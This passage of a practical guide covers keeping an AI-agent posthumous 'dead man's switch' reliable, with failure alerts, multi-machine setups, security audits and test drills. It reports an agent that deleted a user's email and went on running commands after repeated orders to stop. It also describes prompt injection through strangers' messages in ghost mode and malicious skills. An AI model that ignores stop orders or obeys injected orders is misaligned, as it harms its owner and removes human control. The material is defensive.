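A job can also stop after a run of errors. Lavery (2026), in *The Ops Layer That Keeps Your OpenClaw Agents Alive*, reported in April that OpenClaw disabled failing jobs without notification, and that users might not notice for days. But a May copy of OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks* mentions failure notifications, and since the August release OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten failures in a row and explains how to turn it back on. By default, it also sends an alert after two failures, but only if the job already has somewhere to send it. Lavery's jobs may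 have had nowhere to send alerts, or OpenClaw may have improved since April. The August notes list a fix, involving switched-off heartbeats, for the warnings about disabled jobs, which suggests that some of those warnings had gone missing.

Either way, a warning to Ben is useless once he is dead. He should send failure alerts to a friend as well.

Lavery found that updates could reset the permissions for running commands, leaving agents waiting all night for someone to approve each one. Ben's agent would wait indefinitely. But refusing all updates would leave security flaws unfixed. One release in February 2026 fixed a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the owner's machine after a single click.

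Lavery's remedy is a script that contacts the Gateway every five minutes and restarts it if it is down. After three failed restarts in 15 minutes, the script stops trying and shows a notification on the Mac, which is useful while the owner is alive to see it. The script wouldn't have detected the HEARTBEAT.md problem, because the Gateway was running normally.

It would be better for the job that checks the timer to send a friend a short weekly message, such as "Ben's switch is running. He last checked in on Tuesday." The messages stop if the laptop is off, if OpenClaw has disabled the job or if nothing wakes the agent, so the friend can spot a problem without knowing its cause. People are bad at noticing when a message doesn't arrive, so the friend should set a weekly calendar reminder to check for it.

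### Several machines and duplicate actions

Another way to avoid silence is to run the switch in more than one place. PyPI's *Posthumous* describes a small program that does this. The owner installs it on, say, a laptop, a home server and a rented machine, and checks in with a six-digit code from an authenticator app. The machine that receives the code passes the check-in to the others. By default, the program warns the owner after eight days without a check-in, sends a more urgent warning after 12 and triggers after 14.

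Any one machine can trigger the switch. If the machines lose contact with one another, each carries on alone, and two of them may send the same letter. The developer chose this deliberately and describes the preference as "duplicates > silence". It is sensible for letters, since Ben's sister will hardly mind getting two copies, but bad for payments. An owner who adds a script that moves money should make sure that running it twice can't make the same payment twice.

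The slogan leaves out a worse outcome, in which the switch triggers while the person is still alive. Suppose Ben checks in on his laptop every week, but the home server has lost its connection and receives no check-ins for 14 days, so it triggers. When the connection returns, the other machines apparently accept the trigger too, and no check-in can undo it.

Similarly, if a machine has been off long enough to miss the warnings, it runs them all in order when it restarts and then triggers, so Ben could get his final warning moments before the farewell letters go out.

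Since version 0.7, the owner can require several machines to agree before any of them triggers. This keeps the isolated server from triggering on its own, but if too many machines are down when Ben dies, the switch never triggers. Requiring two out of three to agree is reasonable if a friend keeps one of the machines in another house. But all the machines share one secret, so a thief who copies it from any one of them can send valid check-ins after Ben dies and stop the switch from triggering.

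### The security audits of Afterself

Two companies that review software published audits of Afterself on 21 March 2026. The security firm Socket raised one medium-severity alert and labelled the skill suspicious. It found that the skill does what a digital-legacy agent should do and that the other software it installs looks ordinary. But it objected to how much the skill can do without a person, including taking irreversible actions, sending data to any web address the owner has entered, opening the encrypted plans and making the compulsory token transfer.

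Gen Agent Trust Hub also rated Afterself a medium risk. Its findings cover the commands the skill runs on the owner's computer, the ways data can leave that computer, and ghost mode, in which strangers' messages reach an agent that can also open the vault. A stranger could put orders to the agent in a message. Afterself marks where each incoming message begins and ends and instructs the model to ignore any orders inside. This helps but depends on the model following that instruction.

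Neither audit claims that the developers had bad intentions, and most of the behavior they flag is what the product is meant to do. A switch that couldn't take irreversible actions would be safer but useless to some owners. The audits don't test whether the switch triggers at the right time. Socket's audit covers only one version, so Ben should check whether it's the one he has.

The risks in the wider market for skills are a good reason to check. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, installing a skill can give it complete control of the agent's identity. Unit 42 also cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. If a skill starts behaving oddly after the owner's death, the owner won't be there to notice.

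The agent's control panel is another weak point. According to Krebs on Security, O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw servers whose panels were open to the internet. An intruder with access to the panel can filter or alter messages before the owner sees them. On Ben's machine, an intruder could hide the agent's pings until the switch triggers.

### When the agent ignores an order to stop

Willison (2026) reproduces Summer Yue's explanation of why her agent deleted her email. She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

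At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. The agent kept running commands after she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03.

A chat message is a poor emergency stop because it only works if the agent reads it and obeys. A dead owner can't run to the computer as Yue did, and the people who would have to do it instead may not know the switch exists.

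Ben's sister would have trouble stopping his switch by chat even if the agent read every message. Chosen contacts can send Afterself the word "stop", but this ends only ghost mode, and Afterself's instructions include no word for stopping the action plans. OpenClaw lets people manage jobs by chat only if they are on the owner's list or have administrator access. Ben could add his sister to the list, but she could then also edit or run any job, including the one that sends his letters.

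She has better options that don't depend on the model. She can switch off the laptop or have the hosting company stop the server. The executor can withdraw the agent's access to Ben's email and other accounts, which works wherever the agent is running, even on a machine nobody can find. Ben should leave a list of these accounts and how to revoke the agent's access to each, because changing a password doesn't always cancel a key the agent already holds.

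Someone with administrator access can also disable a job, and since the August release, doing so stops a run already in progress. Yue didn't have that option in February, and it might not have helped her because she had started the task in a conversation.

Turning off a laptop only pauses the switch. If Ben's nephew turns it on six months later to look for photos, the first check will find six months of silence and may trigger the switch. A note taped to the lid would help warn him. Anyone who needs the files should keep the laptop offline or start OpenClaw with `OPENCLAW_SKIP_CRON=1`, which keeps scheduled jobs from running.

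### A test routine

Ben can find most of these faults while he is alive by running the following tests in order.

1. *A dry run with harmless actions.* He makes a copy of his plans in which every letter goes to a second address of his own and the only account to close is one he opened for the test. Posthumous has a command for rehearsing the trigger and another for sending test notifications. Ben's OpenClaw job has no safe rehearsal mode, so he has to make the actions themselves harmless. He should also give the agent as much email as it will really have to handle, because Yue's agent passed its small test.
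2. *A missed check-in drill.* With the harmless plans still in place, he sets the timer to an hour and says nothing. He then compares the log with the sequence he expected, from ping to trigger. Later he repeats the drill at full length, with the laptop off for a day in the middle, since a short timer can't reveal what happens after an interruption.
3. *A false-alarm drill with the contacts.* He tells them that a test message will arrive some time that month, but not on which day. One of them should answer in ordinary words, to see how the agent interprets the reply, and one should not answer at all. He also checks that a late "I'm here" from him cancels the escalation.
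4. *A stop drill by someone else.* The agent starts a long, harmless task, such as sending a test message every ten seconds. Ben's sister has to stop it from her own home, using only the written instructions. If she takes 20 minutes, the agent has sent 120 messages. She then restarts the machine to see whether the agent stays stopped.
5. *A yearly review.* Ben checks the contacts' phone numbers, the prepaid balance, the keys that will expire, the version of each skill and the notes on every update since the last review. He should repeat the first two tests after any major update, without waiting for the year to end.

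After testing, Ben has to restore the real plans and the real timer. Leaving the switch with a one-hour timer and real plans would be especially dangerous, so somebody else should read the settings before he arms it.

Passing a single drill is weak evidence that the contacts are reliable. The estimate for Ben's timer was based on his contacts failing to confirm he was alive in only 5% of false alarms. If that rate were correct, a single drill would go well 95% of the time, but it would still go well 80% of the time if the rate were 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 successful drills in a row, which is too many to ask of friends. Drills are useful for finding a wrong number or a contact who deletes messages from unfamiliar software, but the failure rate will remain a guess.

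How often to test depends on how often the switch breaks. Suppose a silent fault appears once every five years on average, and a test every *T* years finds it and lets Ben fix it. If he dies at a random moment, the chance that his switch is broken is

1 − (1 − e^(−*T*/5)) / (*T*/5).

The chance that the switch is broken when it's needed is about 9% with yearly tests and about 0.8% with monthly tests. If he never tests it, there is an 86% chance that it will break within ten years. He won't run five drills a month, but the weekly message to his friend already reveals a dead laptop or a disabled job. The yearly tests can focus on faults that the message doesn't reveal, such as an old address on a farewell letter.
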